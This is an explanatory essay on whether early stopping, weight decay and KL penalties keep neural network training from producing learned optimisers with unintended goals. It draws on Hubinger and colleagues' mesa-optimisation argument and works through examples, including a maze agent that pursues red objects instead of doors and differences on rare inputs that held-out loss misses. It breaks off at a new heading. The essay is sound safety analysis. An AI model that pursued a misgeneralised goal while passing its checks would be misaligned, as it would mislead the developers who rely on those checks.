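# Early stopping and regularisation as limits on what neural network training selects for

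## What early stopping and regularisation are, and what they are asked to prevent

Early stopping and regularisation are two ways of limiting the training of a neural network. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted its training objective as closely as it could, using a rule based on some measure of progress. Regularisation changes the objective by adding a penalty, for example on the size of the network's weights or on distance from the model that training started from. Engineers have long used both against overfitting, in which a network fits the accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Researchers in AI safety have taken up the same methods out of concern that hard training might produce a network that searches, plans or pursues goals of its own. It is not obvious that methods designed to prevent overfitting also prevent this.

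### Training, held-out loss and when to stop

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training runs the network on a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. Lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each training step then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

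θ ← θ − α ∇f(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the loss on the current batch and α for the learning rate, which sets the step size. When the batches are drawn at random, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. An epoch is one pass through all the examples, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. The update rule doesn't refer to plans or goals, so if a trained network contains something like a plan, a long series of small steps towards lower loss produced it.

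Training loss is the average error on the examples that drive these steps. Held-out loss is the error on examples from the same distribution that engineers keep out of training. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and a large gap is the usual sign of overfitting. In the textbook picture, training loss falls throughout while held-out loss falls and then rises, so the right time to stop is when held-out loss is lowest.

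Real held-out loss curves are messier. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one, from a small network trained on a dataset about glass, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best minimum comes at epoch 205, long after a rule that stops at the first rise would have ended training. Most practitioners therefore use a rule with patience, which ends training only after held-out loss has gone a set number of epochs without beating its best value.

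| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Held-out loss | 2.14 | 1.70 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.28 |

With a patience of one, training ends at epoch 5, after the first rise, and the engineer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 4. With a patience of three, training continues past that rise, and the loss reaches a new low of 1.26 at epoch 6. The loss doesn't fall below that in the next three epochs, so training ends at epoch 9 and the engineer goes back to the checkpoint from epoch 6. A patience of five would have reached epoch 11, where the loss is 1.22. The model that is kept therefore comes from an earlier epoch than the one at which training ends, and a longer run can yield a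 better model. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a patience of 20 ends the run at epoch 70 and returns the model from epoch 50, while a patience of 40 ends it at epoch 140 and returns a better one from epoch 100.

Besides patience, Prechelt tested rules that stop training when held-out error exceeds its best value so far by more than a given percentage. In the made-up run, a 2 per cent threshold ends training at epoch 5, and a 5 per cent threshold never triggers. A variant divides the excess by how fast training error is still falling, on the theory that a network that is still learning quickly may bring held-out error back down. Over 1,296 training runs on small networks, the slower rules improved performance on new data by about 4 per cent on average but took about four times as long as the faster ones.

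The choice of which quantity to monitor also matters. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections and measured how far the retained checkpoint fell short of the best one in the full run. No criterion was best in every setting. In one setting on the tabular data, the shortfall at the 95th percentile was about 17 per cent when the criterion was used only to choose among checkpoints from the full run, and about 43 per cent when it was also used to decide when to stop. The experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so these figures should not be applied to them. The general limitation probably does apply, since the decision to stop is made without knowing how further training would have gone.

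Once held-out examples have decided when to stop training, the error on them is an optimistic estimate of the error on new data, because the stopping rule chose the point where it was lowest. *path_boost* (2026), a paper on a package for a different kind of iterative learner, describes the standard remedy, which is a separate test set used for neither training nor stopping.

### What the penalties charge for

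The L2 penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the loss:

f(θ) + (λ′/2) ‖θ‖²

L2 regularisation adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, so doubling a weight quadruples its penalty. Training keeps a large weight only if that weight lowers the ordinary loss by enough to offset the penalty. The coefficient λ′ sets the strength of the penalty.

Weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly at each step:

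θ ← (1 − λ) θ − α ∇f(θ)

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction of its current value at each step. With λ at 0.01, a weight whose gradient is zero loses one per cent per step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace this form back to 1988 and prove that for plain SGD it takes the same steps as an L2 penalty with λ′ = λ/α, where α is the learning rate. Many people therefore use the two names interchangeably. The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its past size. Adam also rescales the pull of an L2 penalty, so the penalty shrinks weights with a history of large gradients less, whereas weight decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the equivalence also fails for SGD with momentum. Weight decay and an L2 penalty are therefore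 different interventions in most modern training.

The KL penalty belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for them, and shifts towards outputs that score well. When developers fine-tune a language model this way, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward: it only approximates what the designers want. If training pushes on it too hard, true performance first rises and then falls, which is known as a Goodhart effect. The penalty holds the model near its starting point:

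maximise E[r] − β D(π ‖ π₀), where D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here r is the proxy reward, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes its purpose as preventing the model from straying far from the initial one. Making a very rare answer common increases the divergence much more than sharpening a preference between answers that are already common. If the starting model is split evenly between two answers, moving to 90–10 gives a divergence of about 0.37 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the starting model gave an answer one time in a thousand, producing it half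 the time gives a divergence of about 2.8 nats.

The L2 penalty depends only on a network's weights, while the KL penalty depends only on its output probabilities. Two networks with identical output probabilities therefore receive the same KL penalty, even if one recalls its answers and the other works them out by search.

### How hard is training pushing?

All these methods are supposed to limit optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training selects for its objective. Researchers measure this pressure in at least four ways.

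The crudest measure of how much selection training applies is the number of training steps. Another is bits of selection, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To calculate it, you rank all possible outcomes by preference and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of that fraction is one bit, so reaching the best thousandth takes about ten bits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure in a theoretical argument, which assumes without measurement that the bits training supplies grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

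Where an objective contains a penalty, the inverse of the penalty's strength can measure optimisation pressure. In the formula above this is 1/β, since a weaker penalty lets the reward have more influence on how far the model moves from its starting point. Similar parameters exist for agents without a reference model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two of them, maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality, which both set how far an agent favours high reward over acting at random. Another measure is the KL divergence itself, calculated after training to show how far the model has moved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead fixes the divergence in advance. Its model maximises the proxy reward subject to a divergence budget K, which the paper describes as constraining optimisation pressure.

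These measures do not convert into one another. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. No weights change, so the number of training steps is zero. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, for a thousand answers. Yudkowsky's measure gives about ten bits, because the winner is in roughly the top thousandth.

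The problem is worse when comparing different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised the same kind of reward model by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for the same gain. With no penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. They also point out that a change in a model can raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, though it gave clean trends within a single method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions that training can take more steps to reach the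 same divergence under a heavier KL penalty, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the divergence. The penalty's strength sets how much each unit of divergence counts against the reward, so a weak penalty is little evidence of how far a short run has moved the model.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses whether optimisation might one day have a universal unit, as information has the bit. No such unit exists for now, so readers can compare a finding that "less optimisation pressure" made a network safer with another only if they know how the pressure was measured.

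### Optimisers, goals and red doors

Early stopping and regularisation are meant to prevent training from producing a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learned optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that does this. The definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; its designer did the searching.

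A system's behaviour is goal-directed if the best way for an observer to predict its actions is to assume that it picks them for their expected effect on some outcome.

A system can behave as if it has a goal without searching internally, and it can search internally without obviously behaving as if it has a goal. For example, a table could store the right turn for every junction of every maze in a large set, filled in by an excellent planner. An observer could predict its moves well by asking which way leads to the exit, yet the table contains no search, and Hubinger and colleagues say that a purely tabular model can never be a learned optimiser. An image classifier, on the other hand, might internally try several interpretations of a blurred photograph and keep the one that scores best. It is searching, but its only output is the word "dog". Hubinger and colleagues note that it is unclear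 whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. They also thought in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser, partly because nobody had a general and precise definition. Evidence about behaviour therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about internal algorithms.

Even when we know that a trained network is itself an optimiser, we still have to find out what it optimises for. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things both collect full reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent walks to a door and the second walks, just as competently, to a red object. The second agent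 shows goal misgeneralisation, which means that it keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended.

Standard early stopping cannot distinguish the two agents in this example, whatever the patience setting. Held-out mazes come from the same distribution as the training mazes, so their doors are also red and both agents get identical held-out scores. A penalty on the weights might favour the agent that needs smaller weights, but there is no general reason why that agent should have the intended goal. "Go to red" may well be easier to represent than "go to the door".

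### Three questions that get run together

The claim that early stopping or regularisation "makes networks safer" can mean that it reduces overfitting, that it stops a learned optimiser from forming, or that if one does form, its goal stays harmless. Good evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Early stopping and regularisation have a long and mostly good record of reducing overfitting, but they have limits. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, reports that networks trained on partly mislabelled data tend to fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones only later, so stopping in between keeps what the network learned from the correct labels. Early stopping tends to help little when the labels are clean and the classes are truly separable. L2 penalties of the usual strength do not prevent a network from fitting its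 whole training set.

None of this determines whether a search procedure forms. A table of memorised answers overfits badly without doing any search. A network that searches may generalise very well, because it can work out answers to cases that training never covered. Held-out loss would then fall as the search formed, and a patience rule would let training continue. Avoiding overfitting does not ensure harmless goals either, since the red-door agent does not overfit by the ordinary measure.

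Still, it is reasonable to hope that these methods help. Gradient descent moves by small local steps, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that it can reach a learned optimiser only if performance improves more or less all the way there. A search algorithm is complicated enough that much of it may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. A shorter run gives it less time to form, and a penalty on weights discourages keeping parts that do not yet help. The finding about mislabelled data fits this picture: if networks learn broad regularities early and odd extras late, stopping early should lose more of the extras. A KL penalty could help in a different way, by keeping the model close to one whose behaviour people have already had a chance to examine. The benefit would also be large, since Hubinger and colleagues note that if training could reliably avoid producing learned optimisers,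 it might not be necessary to solve the problem of giving them the right goals.

How well early stopping and regularisation prevent unwanted structure depends on whether that structure forms late in training and takes a lot of capacity to represent. Memorisation of mislabelled examples meets both conditions, since each example needs its own exception and exceptions take a lot of capacity to store. A search procedure may be more compact, in which case simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler functions among those that fit the data, could favour it.

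## How the two methods change what a network learns

Most of the theory starts by assuming that the training loss is shaped like a smooth bowl. Under that assumption, early stopping and an L2 penalty have nearly the same effect on a network, and short formulas give the size of the effect. The losses of real networks differ from this shape in several ways, some of which matter for safety.

### Steep and shallow directions

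Take one weight θ, and let θ* be the value that fits the training data best. Around θ* the loss is a parabola:

f(θ) = ½ h (θ − θ*)²

Here h is the curvature. If h is large, the loss rises steeply as the weight moves away from θ*, so the data constrain the weight tightly. If h is small, a wide range of values fits almost equally well.

The gradient is h(θ − θ*), so each step of gradient descent with learning rate α closes a fraction αh of the remaining gap. A weight that starts at zero has, after t steps, reached

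θ = [1 − (1 − αh)^t] θ*

With an L2 penalty of strength λ′, training can run to the end, but the end is somewhere else. At the new minimum the pull of the data, h(θ* − θ), exactly balances the pull of the penalty, λ′θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = [h / (h + λ′)] θ*

Networks have many weights, and changing one usually alters the best value of another. A quadratic bowl has a set of perpendicular directions that don't interact like this (the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives), and both formulas hold along each of them. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) derives the two fractions this way and points out that 1/(αt) acts roughly like λ′. Training for longer therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty.

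With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching penalty is 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1. Each method then keeps the following fractions of θ*.

| Curvature h | Early stopping (α = 0.1, t = 100) | L2 penalty (λ′ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The two methods agree very closely in the shallow directions and least closely in the middle ones. The steepest direction gets 90 per cent of the way to θ* in 22 steps, while the direction with h = 0.01 would need about 2,300. Bishop adds up the fractions in the L2 column to get an "effective number of parameters", which is about 1.5 for these four directions. A stronger penalty lowers that number, and further training raises it.

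Curvature comes from the data. In linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features by minimising squared error, the curvature of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. If the features are uncorrelated, one that equals +1 or −1 in every example has a curvature of 1. A feature that takes those values in one example in a hundred, and is zero otherwise, has a curvature of 0.01, so both methods leave only about 9 per cent of its weight.

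This calculation is the same whatever the rare feature represents. The feature could be an accident of a few mislabelled examples, or it could be the only sign of an emergency in which the designers badly want the system to behave differently. Both methods drop what the data determine weakly. They would suppress an unwanted goal or planning routine if it depended on weakly determined directions, but they would leave almost all of it in place if it helped on most of the training examples.

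### How far the match extends

Researchers have long linked the two methods. In *Overtraining, Regularization, and Searching for Minimum with Application to Neural Networks*, Sjoberg and Ljung say that stopping minimisation early has more or less the same properties as adding a penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani make the most precise comparison in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018). They credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) with observing that both methods are spectral filters, meaning that each scales the solution along every direction by a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss in that direction.

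Ali and colleagues make the steps of gradient descent infinitely small, which turns the first fraction into 1 − exp(−th), where t is now training time. No single penalty makes this equal to h/(h + λ′) in every direction. But if the penalty is 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised weights, for any stopping time and any inputs. When both methods are tuned optimally and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

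They also prove that stopped gradient descent is the exact solution of a penalised problem in which each direction has its own penalty. In the worked example, that penalty is about 0.095 for the direction with h = 0.01 and about 0.00003 for the direction with h = 1. Early stopping therefore leaves the weights along steep directions almost unchanged, while a uniform L2 penalty shrinks them by 9 per cent. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) starts from the L2 penalty and obtains the equivalence by tuning it separately for each parameter. It notes that the two methods generally have different risks when the penalty and step size are the same everywhere.

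Early stopping and regularisation have such similar effects that using both may add little. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) tracks the expected error during gradient descent on a problem with 40 examples and 100 features, at four penalty strengths. Stopping early gave a lower error than training to the end only when the penalty strength was below a threshold of about 0.31.

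All of this concerns linear models with squared error. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends the connection, in weaker forms, to smooth convex losses and to logistic regression with more parameters than examples. Unlike a convex loss, the loss of a deep network has many separate valleys. Its curvature also changes as the weights move, so a direction that is shallow at the start may become steep later, and no fixed list of directions describes the whole run.

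In a deep network, a short run keeps the weights close to their starting values, whereas an L2 penalty pulls them towards zero. The starting values are small random numbers, because a network with several layers learns almost nothing if every weight begins at zero. Bishop called early stopping largely ad hoc and recommended explicit penalties for most applications, because the solution depends on the path through weight space, and hence on the random starting weights and the settings of the learning algorithm.

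The bowl-shaped picture of the loss is therefore reliable only close to a minimum. The broader idea that training picks up strongly determined structure first has some support in deep networks. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, cite work that uses this idea to explain why networks often fit correct labels before wrong ones.

### Small weights and simple functions

Bishop pointed out in 1995 that the L2 penalty used in weight decay depends on the units of the inputs. If an engineer changes the units, rescaling the first-layer weights can keep the network's outputs exactly the same, but this changes the penalty. The penalty then favours one of two equivalent networks for no good reason, which is a difficulty for the usual intuition that small weights make for a simple function.

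Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the difficulty much worse. Batch normalisation, the best-known kind, takes the weighted sum entering a unit, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten makes the sum, its mean and its standard deviation all grow tenfold, so the output doesn't change. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) explains the consequence that dividing those weights by ten cuts their L2 penalty to a hundredth while the network computes the same function. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, without making the function simpler.

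Weight decay nevertheless helps such networks, and the reason lies in how fast they learn. Making the weights of a normalised layer a times larger makes the gradient a times smaller. The step is then shorter, the weight vector it has to turn is longer, and the relative change falls by a factor of a². For plain SGD this gives an effective learning rate of

α_eff = α / ‖θ‖²

In layers followed by normalisation, halving the weights makes the effective learning rate four times as large. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it speeds up learning in these layers, which van Laarhoven notes is the opposite of what people expect from a regulariser.

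Changing the length of the weight vector has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector, and each training step along it makes the vector longer. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) compares this effect to a centrifugal force, and weight decay to the centripetal force that pulls the weights back in. Without decay, the weights keep growing and learning slows down. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs of a run without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of a run with it. This difference in learning rates explained nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new data.

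van Laarhoven tried removing the mechanism. He trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reset the weights to length one after every update. The strength of the penalty then almost ceased to matter, except at very high values.

This argument doesn't apply to all parameters. Normalisation layers have adjustable gains and biases, and *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that decay on these can still regularise if some path from them to the output passes through no further normalisation. In the layer normalisation common in transformers, the output is unchanged only if all the weights of the layer grow or shrink together. So weight decay does have some effect on the function the network computes. But if a normalisation layer follows, a unit that takes part in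 an unwanted computation can keep its full influence after decay has shrunk its incoming weights.

The size of the weights is a poor guide to how well a network generalises, even without exact scale invariance. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained ResNet-18s, 18-layer image classifiers, at different initial learning rates and then lowered the rate for all of them. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalised objective, but had different error rates on new images. In another experiment, with training sets small enough for the network to see each image many times, weight decay improved performance on new data but did not stop the network from reaching zero training error.

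They argue that weight decay keeps training noisy. It stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss from shrinking towards zero, so SGD at a high learning rate continues to perturb the weights. They conjecture that this noise favours solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. In their experiments, a measure of this sensitivity varied with learning rate and weight decay much as the conjecture implies. If they are right, weight decay influences which function the network learns, but indirectly and in a way that also depends on the learning rate.

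They conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Experiments on image classifiers and language models can't establish a claim that broad. An obvious place to look for exceptions is grokking, in which small networks generalise long after they have memorised their training data. Still, anyone who relies on weight decay to keep a search procedure from forming needs more evidence than that the weights stayed small.

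### A second descent

The textbook curve of held-out loss has one minimum, and a stopping rule is meant to end training there. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that there can be a second minimum much later. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. In the larger networks, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak around when training error came close to zero, and then fell again, a pattern they named epoch-wise double descent. Medium-sized networks followed the ordinary U-shaped curve, and the smallest ones kept improving throughout training.

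With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum. A stopping rule with ordinary patience would have ended such a run while the error was rising and gone back to the checkpoint from the first minimum. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) states that stopping is beneficial only if the loss at that point is lower than it would be after unlimited training. In the simple models that the paper analyses, a formula gives the loss after unlimited training. For a deep network, an engineer can find it only by continuing to train, which defeats much of the purpose of a stopping rule.

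Epoch-wise double descent seems to need noisy labels. The summary of experiments in Nakkiran and colleagues' paper lists no case of it without added noise, even for the translation transformers, whose error did peak as model size increased. Weight decay did not prevent it in a five-layer network trained on data with 20 per cent of the labels wrong.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at lower noise levels, with ten random seeds for each setting. With clean labels the error kept falling, so there was no early minimum to stop at. Below 2.5 per cent noise, no second descent appeared in networks of any width. In the standard ResNet-18, at noise levels from 2.5 to 5 per cent, stopping early gave a worse model than training to the end. At 10 per cent the error again fell twice, but the first minimum was lower, so an ordinary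 stopping rule did better than training to the end. The rule therefore fails only in a middle band of noise, but engineers seldom know how many of their labels are wrong.

Label noise may not be the only trigger of epoch-wise double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained classifiers to sort simulated collider events into four classes, and found double descent when the classes were unequal in size but not when they were balanced. The unbalanced set had 7 million events and the balanced one 800,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

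Researchers disagree about what causes the second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number grows as training continues. When it is close to the size of the training set, the network can only just fit every example, and fitting the wrong labels damages the rest of what it has learned. Later in training, the network can fit the data in many ways, and SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage.

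Heckel and Yilmaz explain it with the same fractions that come out of the quadratic bowl. In a linear model with far more examples than features, each direction contributes roughly this much to the error on new data:

U(t) = h θ*² (1 − F)² + (s²/n) F², where F = 1 − (1 − αh)^t

F is the fraction learned so far, s² is the variance of the label noise and n is the number of examples. The first term is the signal not yet learned, which falls during training, and the second is the noise learned along with the signal, which rises. Each direction so has its own U-shaped curve, and steeper directions reach their minimum sooner. In the paper's two-feature example, the curvatures are 1 and 0.0225, so the second minimum comes about 46 times later than the first. The sum of the two curves falls, rises and falls again.

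Raising the step size for the slow feature brings the two minima together, which removes the bump and lowers the best achievable error. Heckel and Yilmaz then made a similar change in real networks. The early layers learned faster than the last one in a five-layer convolutional network, but slower in a ResNet-18. Adjusting the step sizes layer by layer eliminated the double descent in both networks and improved the early-stopped model.

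Stephenson and Lee also attribute the second descent to features that are informative but slow to learn. They first tested this by removing fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 largest components of variation. The second descent disappeared and the error on new images got worse, as expected if the missing detail was both useful and slow to learn. They then used the original images but replaced the last layer's weights with an estimate of the values that unlimited training would give. This removed the rise in error before the second descent, and performance was as good as before or better. They regard this result as a counterexample to a strict reading of the complexity hypothesis, but call for more work to settle the matter. The slow-feature account has better evidence so far, though nearly all of it comes from linear models and small image classifiers.

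If that account is correct, the checkpoint at the first minimum lacks some useful features that form slowly. The checkpoint at the end of training has them, along with memorised errors. A useful search procedure that was slow to form would be missing from the early checkpoint but might be present in the later one. An engineer who chose a longer patience setting to improve accuracy could then end up with a network that contains it. None of these experiments examined the networks' internals for search, so this is only a possibility.

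It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent with growing model size has little practical relevance, partly because it generally doesn't show up in scaling studies of language models. Pretraining makes few passes over the data, whereas epoch-wise double descent appeared in networks that saw the same images hundreds or thousands of times.

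### Differences that held-out loss cannot detect

A stopping rule that watches held-out loss can respond only to differences that show up in the held-out examples. Suppose that two models behave identically except on one input in a million. The probability that 100,000 held-out examples, drawn at random, contain no such input is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

Nine times out of ten, the two models get the same held-out loss, so the engineer cannot tell them apart by changing the patience or threshold. The held-out set would need about three million examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one input on which the models differ.

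Including one such input in the validation set would hardly help. If the worse model's loss on that input is higher by 5, a large difference, its average loss over 100,000 examples rises by only 0.00005, far less than the ordinary fluctuation between epochs. Yet a system that handles ten million requests a day from the same distribution would receive about ten such inputs daily.

The training data are little help either, because a million examples contain only about one of these inputs on average. In the linear model, a feature that appears once in a million examples has a curvature of 0.000001. Training for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves it with about 0.001% of its full weight, as does an L2 penalty of 0.1, so the feature has almost no effect on the model's output. A deep network has no such neutral default, and its output on a rare input depends on what it learned from the common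 ones.

An L2 penalty would favour the model with smaller weights, regardless of how the two models behave on the rare input. Developers estimate a KL penalty from a sample of prompts, so, like held-out loss, it can miss differences on rare inputs that the sample doesn't include.

Relying more heavily on the same held-out set doesn't solve the problem. Sjoberg and Ljung warn that extensive use of validation-based stopping can effectively produce an unregularised fit to the training and held-out data combined. More examples from the same source improve the chance of catching the difference when it is rare, but they don't help when it never occurs there, as in the red-door mazes. Someone has to suspect the problem before they will think to build a maze with a blue door.

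## Whether limits on training favour or disfavour learned optimisers

Held-out loss can't distinguish a network that recalls stored answers from one that searches for them, so which one results depends on the kind of network the training procedure tends to find. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a bias towards simple functions could make training favour search. If they are right, the penalties engineers use to reduce overfitting could make a learned optimiser more likely.

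### Search as compression

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it gains nothing from search. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a good move for each, but a player that looks ahead through a tree of moves needs only the rules, a way of judging positions and the search procedure. In this sense a learned optimiser is a compressed policy (a rule for choosing an action in every situation), because the network contains instructions for finding good actions instead of a list of them.

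Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search program can be a shorter description than a stored route even for a single maze. Suppose a general search program for mazes takes 5,000 bits, and every junction offers two turns, so a stored route takes one bit per junction. A stored route with 1,000 junctions is a fifth the length of the search program, but with 6,000 junctions the search program is shorter, and it also solves mazes that training never included. A training procedure that strongly favoured short descriptions would then produce a general maze solver from one long maze.

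They name explicit regularisation of the parameters as one source of this bias towards simplicity. Other sources are built into the architecture, such as weight sharing between parts of a network. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, so a stronger penalty would add to an existing pressure.

Penalising running time would instead favour a stored route, which supplies each turn in one step, while a search may examine thousands of junctions before the first move. Under such a penalty, training would do better to work out good heuristics in advance and store them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned optimisers and penalising running time disfavours them. Early stopping and the usual L2 and KL penalties do not penalise running time.

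Limiting network size has mixed effects. A larger network can represent more algorithms, so these are more likely to include a search procedure that gradient descent can reach by small improvements. But a small network has little room for stored answers, and training can improve its performance only by using that room efficiently, which again favours compression. A network too small to represent any search procedure cannot learn one, but it may also be too small for the task.

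### Dividing up a limited amount of training

Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice between search and stored heuristics with a toy model. Training supplies P bits of selection, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Some of this goes into building a search procedure that contributes x bits of optimisation whenever the network runs, and building it costs f(x). The remainder goes into tuning heuristics. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, so the tuning has to be divided among them. Search works in all of them. The optimisation available in each situation is therefore

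(P − f(x)) / N + x, with f(x) no greater than P

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest.

The paper doesn't specify f, so suppose that f(x) = x² and N = 20. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2x = 20, so the best x is 10, which uses 100 bits. With P = 400, the other 300 bits provide 15 bits of tuning in each situation. With P = 100, x is still 10, but no bits are left for tuning. A shorter run reduces search only when P falls below 100. With P = 49, for example, x is 7.

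Cutting the run by three quarters removes all the tuned heuristics but none of the search. The number of situations matters much more than the length of the run. With P = 400 and four situations, x falls to 2 and each situation gets 99 bits of tuning. With 40 situations, x is 20 and the search procedure takes all 400 bits, leaving none for tuning. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that developers might make learned optimisers less likely by training systems on narrow tasks.

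However, the effect of early stopping depends on assumptions that are easy to change. The table gives the best division of P under four versions of the model, with bits of search listed first and bits of tuning per situation second.

| Version | P = 400 | P = 100 | P = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x², N = 20 | 10 and 15 | 10 and 0 | 8.4 and 0 |
| f(x) = 10x, N = 20 | 40 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 7 and 0 |
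| f(x) = 60 + x² for any search, N = 20 | 10 and 12 | 6.3 and 0 | 0 and 3.5 |
| f(x) = x², N = P/20 | 10 and 15 | 2.5 and 18.8 | 1.8 and 19.1 |

If each bit of search takes the same 10 bits to build, the whole budget goes into search, and stopping early reduces the amount of search in proportion. If search first requires 60 bits of set-up, a run that ends before about P = 73.5 produces no search. In the last version, the number of situations grows as training continues, as it might when a network sees a stream of new data. A short run then covers few situations and the network can rely mostly on stored heuristics, so stopping early removes search but leaves slightly more tuning per situation.

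Training may also not find the best division, because the first 60 bits put into search would bring no improvement. A procedure that always took the most useful next step would keep tuning heuristics and never put any bits into search, even with P = 400. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as "reachability". Real search procedures may bring benefits more gradually, since looking one move ahead can help before a network can look two moves ahead.

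Hubinger and colleagues call many of their simplifying assumptions questionable. They note that limited computing power at run time limits x, and that f may partly depend on N. Real situations also overlap. If each heuristic served five of the 20 situations, tuning would behave as if N were 4, and the best x would fall from 10 to 2. Without an estimate of f for a real network, we can't tell from the model whether early stopping reduces search, but the model does give reason to doubt that less training must mean less search.

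### Training that ends before convergence

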